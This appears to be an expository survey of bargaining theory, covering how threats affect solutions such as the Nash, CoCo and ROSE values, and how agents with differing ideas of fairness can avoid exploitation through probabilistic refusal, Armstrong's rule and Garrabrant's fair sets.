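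| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Individual rationality | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Monotonicity with fixed maximums | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | yes | no | no |

Steinerberger calculates that if each agent's utility runs from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its maximum, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes are at most about 0.37 apart on a graph of the two utilities, while the utilitarian outcome can be about 0.71 from either.

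## Whether threats should affect the division

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all measure each agent's gain from the disagreement point. The examples so far have mostly taken that point as given, but in most conflicts it depends on what the agents would do if they failed to agree. If a firm and a worker can't agree on a wage, the worker can wait, take another job or damage the firm's machines, and the firm's loss differs in each case. An agent that can make disagreement worse for the other side can therefore claim a larger share under the same solution.

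A *threat* is a declared intention to harm the other agent if it refuses a demand, though doing so would not benefit the agent making the threat. Theorists disagree about whether the ability to make threats should get an agent a better deal.

### Committing to a fallback

In 1953 Nash extended his theory to situations in which threats play a role. His model has two stages. First, each agent commits itself to a fallback, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The two fallbacks together determine the disagreement point, and the agents then bargain from there and reach the Nash solution. (Nash called every fallback a threat, even one that hurts nobody.)

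The agents foresee the second stage, so they choose their fallbacks for their effect on the deal. Every deal they might reach lies on the Pareto frontier, so their interests in the first stage are directly opposed, and the model gives a single pair of payoffs.

When the firm and the worker bargain over 100 dollars a day and get nothing while they argue, each gets 50. If the worker could damage machines during a dispute, at a daily cost of 30 dollars to the firm and 10 dollars in fines to the worker, disagreement would leave the firm with −30 and the worker with −10. An agreement would be worth 140 dollars more in total, and an equal split of that gain would give the worker 60 and the firm 40. The worker would earn an extra 10 dollars without damaging any machines. If the fines were 40 dollars, the same threat would leave the worker with only 45. In this example, a threat helps the agent making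 it only if carrying it out would cost the target more than it would cost that agent.

The commitment has to be binding, because a worker whose threat has failed won't want to pay the fines. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply Nash's approach to agents who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's one-shot model.

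### The CoCo value

Nash's model becomes simpler with *transferable utility*, which means that the agents can pay each other in a currency that each values at the same constant rate. They can then choose whatever yields the largest total, V, and divide it however they like. If their fallbacks would give them d₁ and d₂, the Nash solution splits the gain equally, so agent 1 gets

d₁ + (V − d₁ − d₂)/2 = V/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

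The fallbacks matter only through d₁ − d₂, agent 1's lead over agent 2. Agent 1 wants this lead to be as large as possible, and agent 2 wants it to be as small as possible. If the agents can randomize, a contest like this has a definite value L: agent 1 can guarantee an expected lead of at least L, and agent 2 can hold it to at most L. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, define the *CoCo value*, short for cooperative-competitive value, as

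V/2 + L/2 for agent 1 and V/2 − L/2 for agent 2.

In the main example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport, where 40 people a day want a hot dog, and a beach, where 100 do. If they choose the same place, they share its customers. Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 earns $2.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
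| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The largest total is 240, with vendor 1 at the airport and vendor 2 at the beach. In the contest for the lead, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 trails by 50. The CoCo value is therefore 120 − 25 = 95 for vendor 1 and 120 + 25 = 145 for vendor 2. To reach this division, vendor 1 works at the airport and vendor 2 pays it 55 dollars. This looks reasonable, because each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both would go there without a deal.

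The result is harder to accept when one agent can harm another. Suppose Bob can choose one of three actions, and Alice can only pay him.

| Bob's action | Alice gets | Bob gets | Bob's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore Alice | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Help Alice | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Harm Alice | −20 | 3 | 23 |

The largest total payoff is 12, which they get when Bob helps Alice. If Bob couldn't harm Alice, his best lead would be 4, and the CoCo value would give him 6 + 2 = 8 and Alice 4. He would help her, and she would pay him 6. Because he can harm her, his best lead is 23, so he gets 6 + 11.5 = 17.5 and Alice gets −5.5. He still helps her, but she now pays him 15.5. Bob would do worse by harming Alice than by ignoring her, and he never harms her, but having the option raises his payoff by 9.5. Alice ends up worse off than if he had ignored her.

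Choosing a different bargaining solution doesn't help. Howard Raiffa built a similar two-stage theory on the egalitarian solution, and Kalai and Rosenthal built one on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Kalai and Kalai point out that all these theories give the same answer when utility is transferable. This is because each underlying solution then splits the gain over disagreement equally.

### Harsanyi's general solution

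Agents often can't transfer utility to each other at a constant rate. In 1963 Harsanyi extended Nash's theory to any number of agents without assuming that they can. Diffractor, a writer on LessWrong, arrived at the same solution in 2022 while trying to extend the CoCo value, and then learned that Harsanyi had found it first.

Diffractor's version starts from the weights at a Pareto-optimal outcome and treats them as exchange rates for an imaginary currency. We convert the agents' utilities into this currency, compute the CoCo value, and convert the result back. If this gives the outcome we started from, no agent owes another any currency, and the outcome is a solution.

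At the even split of the pie, the weights are 1 and 1.41, so in the imaginary currency agent 1 has 0.5 and agent 2 has 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. If the agents disagree, all either can do is go without pie, so the CoCo value gives each half the total, or 0.75. Agent 2 would owe agent 1 a payment of 0.25, so the even split is not a solution. When agent 1 has two thirds of the pie, the weights are 1 and 1.15, both agents have 0.67 in the currency, and no payment is due. This split is the Nash solution. In every bargaining problem with a fixed disagreement point, the scheme selects the outcome with the largest Nash product.

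When there are three or more agents, groups of them can make threats too. The scheme then uses the *Shapley value*. If the agents join a group one at a time in random order, each agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which its arrival increases the group's worth. A group's worth depends on how far it could get ahead of all the other agents in a contest. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) describes a theorem by Kohlberg and Neyman that supports this approach when utility is transferable. The theorem shows that only one value satisfies five axioms, one of which concerns how the threats of opposing groups balance. For two agents, this value agrees with Nash's.

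The question is less settled for three or more agents than for two. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends both Kohlberg and Neyman's value and the CoCo value to games that move through a series of states. The two extensions always give the same result for two agents but can differ for more.

### The case for counting threats

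Bob can harm Alice. If he is committed to doing so when the talks fail, a rule based on the assumption that he would ignore her understates what she would lose by refusing.

Kalai and Kalai add an argument about incentives. Two neighbours share a lawn that one of them should water. The one who waters gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both water or neither does, both get nothing. The CoCo value is 3 each, so one of them waters and the other pays 2. Now suppose neighbour 2's sprinkler breaks. Neighbour 1 would water the lawn even without being paid, but if neighbour 2 could therefore enjoy it for free and get 5, both neighbours would want to break their own sprinklers first. To prevent this, Kalai and Kalai require that no agent ever gain by losing an option, which means neighbour 2 still has to pay.

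Kalai and Kalai also note that either neighbour can make a commitment. Neighbour 2 could refuse to discuss payment, but neighbour 1 could leave the gardener an irrevocable instruction to water only if neighbour 2 pays 4. The CoCo value balances the two. They admit that it may be the wrong answer if neighbour 1 owns the lawn and neighbour 2 merely likes looking at it.

When the agents have no private information, the axiom about losing options and four others determine the CoCo value. The other four require that the agents reach the largest total payoff, that adding a constant to an agent's payoffs adds the same constant to that agent's value, that redundant actions don't affect the values, and that an agent whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome gets at least as large a value.

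1. Suppose Bob can only harm Alice, but Alice can choose to replace the result with −5.5 for her and 17.5 for Bob. Bob is ahead by 23 either way, so he must get 23 more than Alice. The largest total is 12, so he gets 17.5.
2. Give Bob back his other two actions. More options can't hurt him, so he still gets at least 17.5.
3. Take away Alice's extra option. She can't gain from losing it, and the largest total is still 12, so Bob still gets at least 17.5.

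This leaves the original game. A similar argument shows that Alice gets at least −5.5, so the CoCo value is the only possibility.

The CoCo value doesn't reward every threat. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, agent 1 can give both agents a payoff of 2, or leave agent 2 with nothing and still get 2 itself. The CoCo value gives agent 1 a payoff of 3 and agent 2 a payoff of 1. If punishing agent 2 would instead leave agent 1 with a huge loss, the CoCo value gives each agent 2. A common alternative, which measures each agent's position by what it can guarantee itself, gives 3 and 1 in both cases, so it rewards agent 1 even for a threat that would be ruinous to carry out.

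### The case against counting threats

Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that the CoCo value rewards agents for inventing ways to hurt each other. Suppose you acquire an option that makes no difference to you but that I would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid. If I can't protect myself, your lead grows by 1,000 dollars, and I owe you 500 dollars for nothing. So you would spend up to 500 dollars to acquire the option. If I acquired a similar option against you, the payments would cancel out, but we would both have wasted our money, and we would each have a way to hurt the other that one of us might use if talks broke down.

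Avoiding this requires giving up one of the axioms, and Diffractor gives up the axiom that having more options can't hurt a player. In Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves. A steering wheel could leave the driver worse off, because the opponent could then ask the driver to swerve some of the time.

This objection applies to the second step of the proof. Alice might pay a great deal to someone who would otherwise harm her through no choice of his own, but it doesn't follow that she should pay as much to someone who could ignore her. Paying in the second case would give people like Bob a reason to acquire the ability to harm her.

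One reader of Diffractor's posts replied that the ugliness of these threats doesn't count against the theory. Agents who care about each other already have that concern in their utilities, and our moral discomfort reflects agreements that people have already reached. Threats seem to undo those agreements and return everyone to the start. This is a fair reply if the theory is meant to describe a struggle between agents with no prior agreements. It is less convincing as a reason to adopt the CoCo value, because agents who can choose a rule in advance will want one that doesn't start an arms race. (An agent can also protect itself by adopting a surrogate goal, which gives threats something harmless to target.)

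### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor's first proposal keeps the equal split of the gain but requires the fallback, or disagreement point, to be a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal gives each agent a recommended action, and no agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs. For example, the drivers in Chicken could toss a coin to decide which one Dares and which one Swerves. If talks fail, each agent therefore has a reason to carry out its part of the fallback, apart from any effect on the deal.

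If they disagree, Bob does best by ignoring Alice, which gives her 0 and him 4. If they split the gain of 8 from agreement equally, Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 8, whether or not he could harm her. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and a mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

But a game often has many correlated equilibria. In Chicken, they can produce any point on the frontier from (5, 1) to (1, 5), so the drivers would first have to bargain over which one to use as the fallback. Diffractor also found no clear way to extend the proposal to more than two agents, because what a group can get depends on whether everyone else is united or divided.

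The proposal is also very sensitive to small changes in what the agents want. Suppose harming Alice gives Bob 4.01 instead of 3. Harming her is now his best action in a disagreement, so the fallback becomes −20 for Alice and 4.01 for him, and his payoff from the deal rises from 8 to about 18. Bob would therefore benefit from coming to enjoy harming Alice slightly more before they bargain. A comment on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* raises this kind of incentive to change one's preferences.

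The same comment questions whether harsh fallbacks are unrealistic. Diffractor argues that an agent picks a harsh fallback only because it expects the other to give in. But an updateless agent chooses a whole policy at once, and its options include driving straight if the talks fail. If that policy brings it better deals overall, the agent will follow it, so a theory that assumes a milder fallback would mispredict what it does. The comment suggests using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback. This is sensible where there are past breakdowns to learn from, but agents who always reach agreement have none.

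### The ROSE value when only Bob can act

Later in 2022 Diffractor proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction", which rests on an axiom of *threat resistance*. Suppose each agent has buttons that destroy any amount of anyone's utility, up to some limit. An agent can press a button alongside any ordinary action, and pressing it carries no penalty in itself. The axiom requires that adding these buttons leave everyone's value unchanged.

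When only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him, four further axioms imply that Bob gets the most he could get without a deal and Alice gets the rest. The axioms are that each agent gets at least what it can guarantee itself, redundant actions make no difference, the agents reach the largest total, and Bob never gains by losing actions. In the example, Bob helps Alice and she pays him 2, which is exactly what he gives up by helping. Bob ends up with 4 and Alice with 12 − 4 = 8.

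The proof starts from a simpler game and turns it into the real one.

1. Suppose Bob can either help Alice, for payoffs of 10 to her and 2 to him, or press a special button that gives Alice 8 and him 4. He can guarantee himself 4, and Alice gets at least 8 whatever he does. The largest total is 12, so these must be their values.
2. Give Bob the buttons that destroy utility. By threat resistance, the values stay the same.
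3. Add the options of ignoring and harming Alice. Bob could already produce the same results by pressing the special button and destroying 8 units of Alice's utility, or 28 of hers and 1 of his own. Both options are redundant, so the values stay the same.
4. Take away the special button and the buttons that destroy utility. Bob can't gain from this, so he gets at most 4. He can still guarantee himself 4 by ignoring Alice. He therefore gets exactly 4, and Alice gets 8.

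Without the option to harm Alice, the values are the same.

| Rule | Bob can harm Alice: Alice, Bob | Bob can't harm Alice: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | −5.5, 17.5 | 4, 8 |
| Equal split from an equilibrium | 4, 8 | 4, 8 |
| ROSE value | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |

The ROSE value also changes only slightly if Bob comes to enjoy harming Alice. If harming her would give him 4.01, the ROSE value gives him 4.01 and Alice 7.99.

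With this protection, however, Bob gains nothing from helping. If the agents instead split the gain over an equilibrium equally, he would get half of it and still couldn't profit from his original threat. But that rule fails when his preferences change slightly, and Diffractor found no other rule for this case that resisted threats, changed smoothly, and never left Bob worse off for having more actions.

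### The ROSE value when both can act

If both agents can act, the ROSE value is the average of what they would get if each had the first move. Agent 1 moves first by committing to a strategy. It expects agent 2 to respond in whatever way is best for agent 2, and pays it just enough to respond in the way that maximizes their total instead. For each strategy, agent 1 can therefore keep

(the largest total given that strategy) − (the most agent 2 can get given that strategy).

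Let S₁ be the largest amount agent 1 can keep in this way. Agent 2 then offers agent 1 the same amount to help bring about the best outcome overall, and keeps the remaining V − S₁. If agent 2 moves first, it gets S₂ and agent 1 gets V − S₂. On average, agent 1 gets

V/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2.

This is the formula for the CoCo value with S₁ − S₂ in place of L. If agent 1 chooses a strategy that destroys 100 units of agent 2's utility whatever agent 2 does, the largest total and agent 2's best payoff both fall by 100. The difference between them stays the same, so agent 1 gains nothing.

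In the vendor example, if vendor 1 moves first, it goes to the beach. Vendor 2 would earn $100 by joining it and $80 at the airport, so vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $20 to go to the airport and keeps $80. Vendor 2 then suggests switching places, pays vendor 1 enough to leave it with the same $80, and keeps $160. If vendor 2 moves first, it goes to the beach and pays vendor 1 $10 to go to the airport. Vendor 2 keeps $190 and vendor 1 gets $50. Averaged over the two orders, vendor 1 gets $65 and vendor 2 gets $175.

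The CoCo value gave the vendors 95 and 145 dollars. Neither vendor was making a threat, so the ROSE value does more than remove the effect of threats; it also favours the agent that can keep more when it moves first. Vendor 2 keeps 190 dollars when it moves first, and vendor 1 keeps 80.

With more agents, Diffractor averages over all the orders in which they could move. An earlier version treated groups as single agents and used Shapley values, but it gave some agents less than they could guarantee themselves. Diffractor's example is a group house with a bomb that will explode unless someone pays it a dollar. Whichever side the bomb joins has to bear that cost, so the formula counts the bomb as a burden. It therefore gives the bomb almost nothing for not exploding, and an agent in the bomb's position would do better to explode.

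### What the ROSE value leaves unsolved

Threat resistance covers only unconditional harm. Suppose Bob can only help or ignore Alice, but Alice now has a device that takes 100 from him if he ignores her and does nothing if he helps. If she moves first, she turns it on. The most Bob can get then falls from 4 to 2, so she keeps 10 instead of 8. If Bob moves first, he still gets 4 and she still gets 8. On average, the device raises her value from 8 to 9 and lowers his from 4 to 3.

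So conditional threats can still benefit the agent who makes them, as Diffractor acknowledges. But Alice would gain no more from a device that took 1,000, because her gain depends on what she gets when Bob complies. Under the CoCo value, the same device would raise her payoff from 4 to 10. Diffractor later reported a different rule that provably avoids this problem, though much of the work on it was unfinished.

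For agents who can't pay each other, Diffractor applies the ROSE value in the imaginary currency that the weights define. A *ROSE point* equalizes how far each agent falls short of its maximum, using the weights at that outcome, whereas the Nash solution equalizes the agents' weighted gains over disagreement. When the agents divide the pie, agent 1 gets about 56% of it at the ROSE point. The weights there are 1 and 1.33, and the agents fall short by 0.44 and 0.33, so both weighted shortfalls are about 0.44.

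The disagreement point now matters only because it limits what each agent could ask for. Suppose agent 2 would lose 10 units of utility if the agents disagreed, perhaps because agent 1 has acquired a weapon. The Nash solution would then give agent 1 more than 99% of the pie. The ROSE point stays the same, because agent 1 could never ask for more than the whole pie. If both weights are positive, ROSE points are also at least as good for both agents as a coin toss whose winner picks its favourite outcome.

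However, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE points. Suppose the agents can reach (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), along with the lotteries between them. Then (0.7, 0.7) is a ROSE point with equal weights. The point (0.6, 0.8) is also one, with weights of 1 and 2, since the shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and (0.8, 0.6) is one by symmetry. Two agents who accept the theory can still insist on different points. Diffractor suggests treating the choice between these points as a new bargaining problem and repeating the process until the remaining differences are tiny, but isn't sure what the disagreement point for each new round should be.

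A reader raised the more ordinary problem that bakers couldn't make a living if prices followed the ROSE value. If Bob has already baked some bread and doesn't care whether he gives it to Alice or throws it away, then under the ROSE value she should pay him only a cent. The same reader suggested that Bob phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she would have to promise him $1.01 to make baking worthwhile. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can promise $2.02, to be paid only if she does.

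If Alice and Bob agree beforehand, Bob covers his costs but makes a profit of only a cent. He does much better if the game lets him name a price. Suppose the bread is worth 5 dollars to Alice and is sold only if both name the same price. Whoever moves first can then insist on their own price, and the ROSE value splits the 4-dollar gain equally, which gives a price of 3 dollars.

But an agent that can commit to helping only if paid can also commit to doing harm unless paid. In the original example, suppose Bob can commit to helping Alice if she pays 30 and harming her otherwise. He gets 32 if he moves first and 4 if Alice does. His ROSE value is then 18, slightly more than the 17.5 he got from the CoCo value. The theory therefore needs a way to let Bob charge for bread but not for leaving Alice unharmed, and the payoffs alone don't provide one.

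## Refusing unfair offers without giving up all cooperation

Every rule so far, from the Nash solution to the ROSE value, can divide the gains between two agents if both accept it, but agents that accept different rules may gain nothing. In Yudkowsky's four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that thinks (12, 12) is fair has good reason to refuse an offer of (9, 14), even though both agents then get only 8. But the other agent may honestly think that (12, 12) gives it too little, and refuse that for the same reason.

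An agent's *fair point* is the Pareto-optimal outcome that it regards as fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes a rule for agents whose fair points differ. Under this rule, an agent accepts less than its own fair point would give it only if the other agent also gets less than that same point would give the other agent.

### Accepting less only if the other agent loses too

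Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair and the other agent thinks (11, 13) is fair. (If you get 11, the other agent can actually get at most about 12.7, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) If you accept (11, 13), the other agent gains 1 by holding its view of fairness, and any agent that can predict your choice has a reason to adopt the same view. If you insist on (12, 12), you both get 8.

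You can safely accept (10, 11), however. You get 2 less than you consider fair, but the other agent gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with you, so claiming more has left it worse off. Likewise, the other agent can accept (10, 11) because you get only 10, less than the 11 it thinks you deserve.

To find such a compromise, each agent can list the outcomes it will accept, starting at its own fair point and continuing with outcomes that are progressively worse for both agents. In Yudkowsky's example, your list begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so each step lowers your payoff by 2 and the other agent's by 1. Suppose the frontier is all pairs that sum to 200, and the other agent's list begins (90, 110), (89, 108), (88, 106). After ten steps both lists reach (80, 90), and the agents settle there.

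The other agent would have got 100 at your fair point, so it lost 10 by claiming 110. If it had claimed 112, the lists would have met at (76, 88), which is even worse for it. Against an agent with a fixed list, claiming more always gets you less. Claiming less gets you more in that encounter, but if other agents know you lower your claims, they have a reason to raise theirs.

The rule gives up the Pareto frontier by design. If the agents met halfway between their fair points, at (95, 105), the other agent would gain 5 by claiming 110 and 10 by claiming 120. In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Yudkowsky presents his approach as a response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can reach the frontier without giving agents a reason to lie about their utilities.

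The penalty also has to leave the other agent worse off once we count its opportunities elsewhere. Suppose you offer to sell someone half as many paperclips as they wanted, at an unfairly low price. If they can get the same offer next door, this does not penalize them, because they end up with all the paperclips they wanted for less money.

### Accepting by chance

A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a way to waste less. If the other agent insists on (11, 13), you accept with 80% probability, and if you refuse, you both get 8. The other agent expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get at your fair point. You expect 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.4, so both of you do better than at (10, 11).

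In general, let D be the other agent's disagreement utility, F the utility you think is fair for it, and O the larger utility it demands. You accept with probability

(F − D)/(O − D).

At exactly this probability, the other agent loses nothing by demanding too much, so you accept with a slightly lower probability to give it a reason to be fair. If you accept (11, 13) only 79% of the time, its expected payoff is 11.95.

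By the same formula, you can accept the offer of (9, 14) two thirds of the time, which gives the other agent an expected 12 and you an expected 8.67. That is more than the 8 you would get by always refusing, and the other agent still gains nothing by making the offer. As with a flat refusal, you need a commitment or an updateless policy to stick to this.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use this idea at work. Before a performance review, an employee of a financial technology company told their boss how likely they were to stay: 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if the company put them on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, so the scheme relied on trust. One reader doubted that such a schedule could get a better offer than refusing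 anything below half. The reader is right about deterrence, since a flat refusal punishes low offers more, but responding probabilistically saves some of the deals that honest disagreement would otherwise destroy.

### The ultimatum game

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a division of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if not, both get nothing.

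Yudkowsky compares what decision theories recommend for the responder. A causal agent accepts $1, because refusing would leave it with nothing. An evidential agent also accepts, because it has already seen the offer and refusing can't be evidence of a better one. A proposer that can predict either of them offers $1. An updateless responder that refuses everything below $9 gets $9 from a causal proposer that foresees these refusals.

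If both agents are updateless, each wants the other to accommodate its policy, and neither has an obvious advantage. A responder that accepts everything will receive low offers, but one that refuses everything below $5 gets nothing from a proposer that honestly thinks $4.99 is fair. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that the responder accept an offer of q dollars, where q < 5, with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

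| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The exponent is slightly above 1, so a less generous proposer always expects a slightly smaller payoff. The responder loses far more than the proposer, but the incentive depends on the proposer being unable to gain.

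A slope this gentle may not deter a proposer that hopes to meet a more lenient responder. Suppose some responders accept $3 with a probability of 90%, which gives the proposer $6.30 on average. If everyone else follows the table, offering $3 pays better than offering $5 once about 1 responder in 80 is this lenient. Yudkowsky calculates that if everyone else accepts $3 only 70% of the time, more than 1 responder in 14 has to be this lenient. A steeper slope therefore deters exploitation better, but it also makes honest disagreements about what is fair more likely to end without a deal.

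Random refusals can be useful in economic models that assume no standard of fairness. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) studies ultimatums that the responder observes imperfectly. The responder must sometimes refuse, even when both sides know each other's preferences, and refusal becomes more likely as the observations become noisier.

Yudkowsky's policy also works only if a refusal is final. Suppose the proposer can offer $1 and, if the responder refuses, come back with $5. The proposer then expects about 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5 = $7.20, and the responder expects only $2.80. The responder could prevent this by refusing all later offers, including fair ones. But a proposer may also return for an honest reason, such as learning that its alternatives are worse than it thought, and a responder that can't tell the difference will lose some good deals.

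The proposer can also randomize. If it thinks $5 is fair but faces a robot that accepts only $9, it should offer $9 with a probability of at most about 55%. If proposers always gave in to simple machines, responders would turn themselves into simple machines. But Yudkowsky applies this only to robots that someone designed. There is no reason to refuse a harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain. An agent therefore has to distinguish demands from natural obstacles, and others have a reason to blur the difference, perhaps by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate.

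### Giving each agent what the other thinks is fair

In the discussion of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Armstrong proposed the simpler rule that each agent gets what the other thinks is fair for it. You think the other agent deserves 12, and it thinks you deserve 11, so the outcome is (11, 12). The agents can reach this outcome with a lottery that has a 37.5% chance of your fair point, a 50% chance of the other agent's, and a 12.5% chance of disagreement.

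This is better for both agents than (10, 11), and Armstrong's rule has this advantage over the lists in general. Under Yudkowsky's rule, neither agent lets the other have more than it thinks fair while getting less than its own fair share. So when the fair points conflict, you can get at most 11 and the other agent at most 12. Armstrong's rule gives both agents these maximums, while the lists always fall short of them.

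In the example where the lists met at (80, 90), Armstrong's rule gives (90, 100). Each step in that example reduced the payoff of the agent that made the list by twice as much as the other agent's. If the ratio had been ten to one, the lists would have met at about (88.9, 98.9). As the penalty on the other agent approaches zero, the meeting point approaches Armstrong's outcome.

But under Armstrong's rule, your payoff depends only on the other agent's fair point, so exaggerating your own affects only what the other agent gets. If you announced that (14, 9) is fair, the outcome would become (11, 9). You would still get 11, and the other agent would lose 3.

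One reader objected that this lets each agent punish the other without lowering its own payoff. An agent that cares only about its own payoff is indifferent to using this power. The reader imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for others when their own payoff is the same. An agent could also use this power as leverage, by promising to be more generous about the other's share if the other does the same. Armstrong acknowledged that such negotiations leave room for blackmail.

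With even a small penalty, an agent that causes this harm also loses something itself. If your list starts at (110, 90) instead of (100, 100), and each step again reduces its maker's payoff by ten times as much as the other agent's, you lose about 1.1 and the other agent loses about 11.1. This deters an agent that is indifferent to the other, but not one willing to lose 1.1 to hurt it. The same reader expected agents who can read each other's decision procedures to need almost no penalty, and agents who trust each other less to need a larger one.

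Another proposal would eliminate the waste by giving the leftover surplus to a third party. With Armstrong's outcome of (90, 100), this party would get the remaining 10. The third party would then have a reason to bribe each agent to say that the other deserves less, so the agents must be able to detect bribes or make them unprofitable. The scheme also fails if everyone has to take part in the deal, because there is no outsider to receive the surplus.

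### Garrabrant's fair sets

Two agents' lists of acceptable outcomes may have no outcome in common. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a condition under which agents with different ideas of fairness always have some outcome they can all accept.

Each agent chooses probabilities for its actions, and an outcome x consists of everyone's choices. Each agent i has a *fair set*, the set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which the agent exploits someone else. Garrabrant requires that the fair set come from a rule gᵢ, which assigns to every outcome x a set of acceptable choices for agent i. An outcome x is in the fair set exactly when the agent's actual choice xᵢ is in gᵢ(x).

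The rule has to satisfy three conditions. There must always be at least one acceptable choice, so whatever the others do, the agent can avoid being exploited. Any mixture of two acceptable choices must also be acceptable. Finally, the acceptable choices must not jump abruptly as the others change what they do. (In technical terms, gᵢ has nonempty convex values and a closed graph.)

Combining everyone's rules gives a map from each outcome to a set of outcomes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some outcome belongs to the set the map assigns to it. In that outcome, every agent's choice is acceptable to that agent, so the outcome lies in all the fair sets at once. The agents then pick an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within this overlap. Such an outcome exists because the overlap is closed and bounded. We can find one by taking the outcomes in the overlap that are best for agent 1,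 then choosing the best of these for agent 2.

Garrabrant's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Their utilities are

u₁ = 2p₂ − p₁ and u₂ = 2p₁ − p₂,

so both get 1 from full cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Suppose each agent considers itself exploited if the other gets more. Agent 1 then accepts any outcome in which it cooperates no more often than agent 2, and agent 2 does the same. The fair sets overlap where the probabilities are equal, and the best such outcome is full cooperation.

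Now suppose each agent thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each would then get 1.1 and the other 0.8. To discourage the other from holding out for more, each agent also requires that the other lose 0.1 for every unit by which it falls short of 1.1 itself. Agent 1 therefore accepts an outcome if

u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁) = 0.69 + 0.1u₁,

and agent 2 accepts it if u₁ ≤ 0.69 + 0.1u₂. The best outcome that meets both conditions has equal utilities u = 0.69 + 0.1u, so each agent gets 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77.

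Each agent wanted only 0.1 more than full cooperation would give it, but both end up with 0.23 less. Most of the loss comes from the fair points, because in this game an agent that takes an extra 0.1 leaves the other with 0.2 less. Armstrong's rule would therefore give each agent only 0.8, and the penalty accounts for the remaining 0.03 of the loss.

Choosing an outcome within the overlap can still be a problem. In Garrabrant's third example, agent 1 only requires that agent 2 not get more than agent 1, and agent 2 considers any outcome fair as long as agent 2 cooperates. The overlap runs from (1, 1), where both cooperate, to (2, −1), where agent 1 defects. Every outcome on this line is Pareto-optimal within the overlap, and the procedure simply picks one.

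Fair sets also don't guarantee individual rationality. If agent 1 has the fair set from the second example and agent 2 always defects, agent 1 can cooperate 30% of the time without counting as exploited, because agent 2 then gets 0.6, which is below the limit of 0.69 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. But agent 1 gets −0.3, when defecting would give it 0. It can avoid this by also requiring at least 0 for itself. Yudkowsky's original definition similarly requires that, if bargaining fails, an agent get less than its disagreement payoff only if the other does too.

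One reader asked whether the agents could repeat the procedure, treating the outcomes that are Pareto-optimal in the overlap as a new bargaining problem. Garrabrant replied that they couldn't, because an agent in the new problem could no longer rule out outcomes through its own actions alone. Garrabrant stopped working on the series so that a coauthor could turn it into a formal paper, and later referred a reader to Diffractor, who then proposed the ROSE value.

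### How much honest agents can lose

Yudkowsky calls the source of the fair point "magical" because his rule covers only what an agent should do once it has one. An agent might take it from the Nash solution or one of its rivals. Agents whose fair points are close together lose little. For example, when agent 1 favours the Nash division of the pie and agent 2 favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, Armstrong's rule gives 61.8% to agent 1 and 33.3% to agent 2, so they waste about 5%.

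Armstrong's rule wastes more when people disagree more about what is fair. If two people each think they deserve 60 of 100 dollars, it wastes 20 dollars, and if each thinks they deserve 90, it wastes 80. In the example where Bob can help, ignore or harm Alice, suppose Bob thinks the CoCo value is fair and Alice thinks the ROSE value is. Alice thinks Bob should get 4, which he can get by ignoring her. He has nothing to gain from any deal she considers fair, so they lose the whole surplus of 8 even if both are honest.

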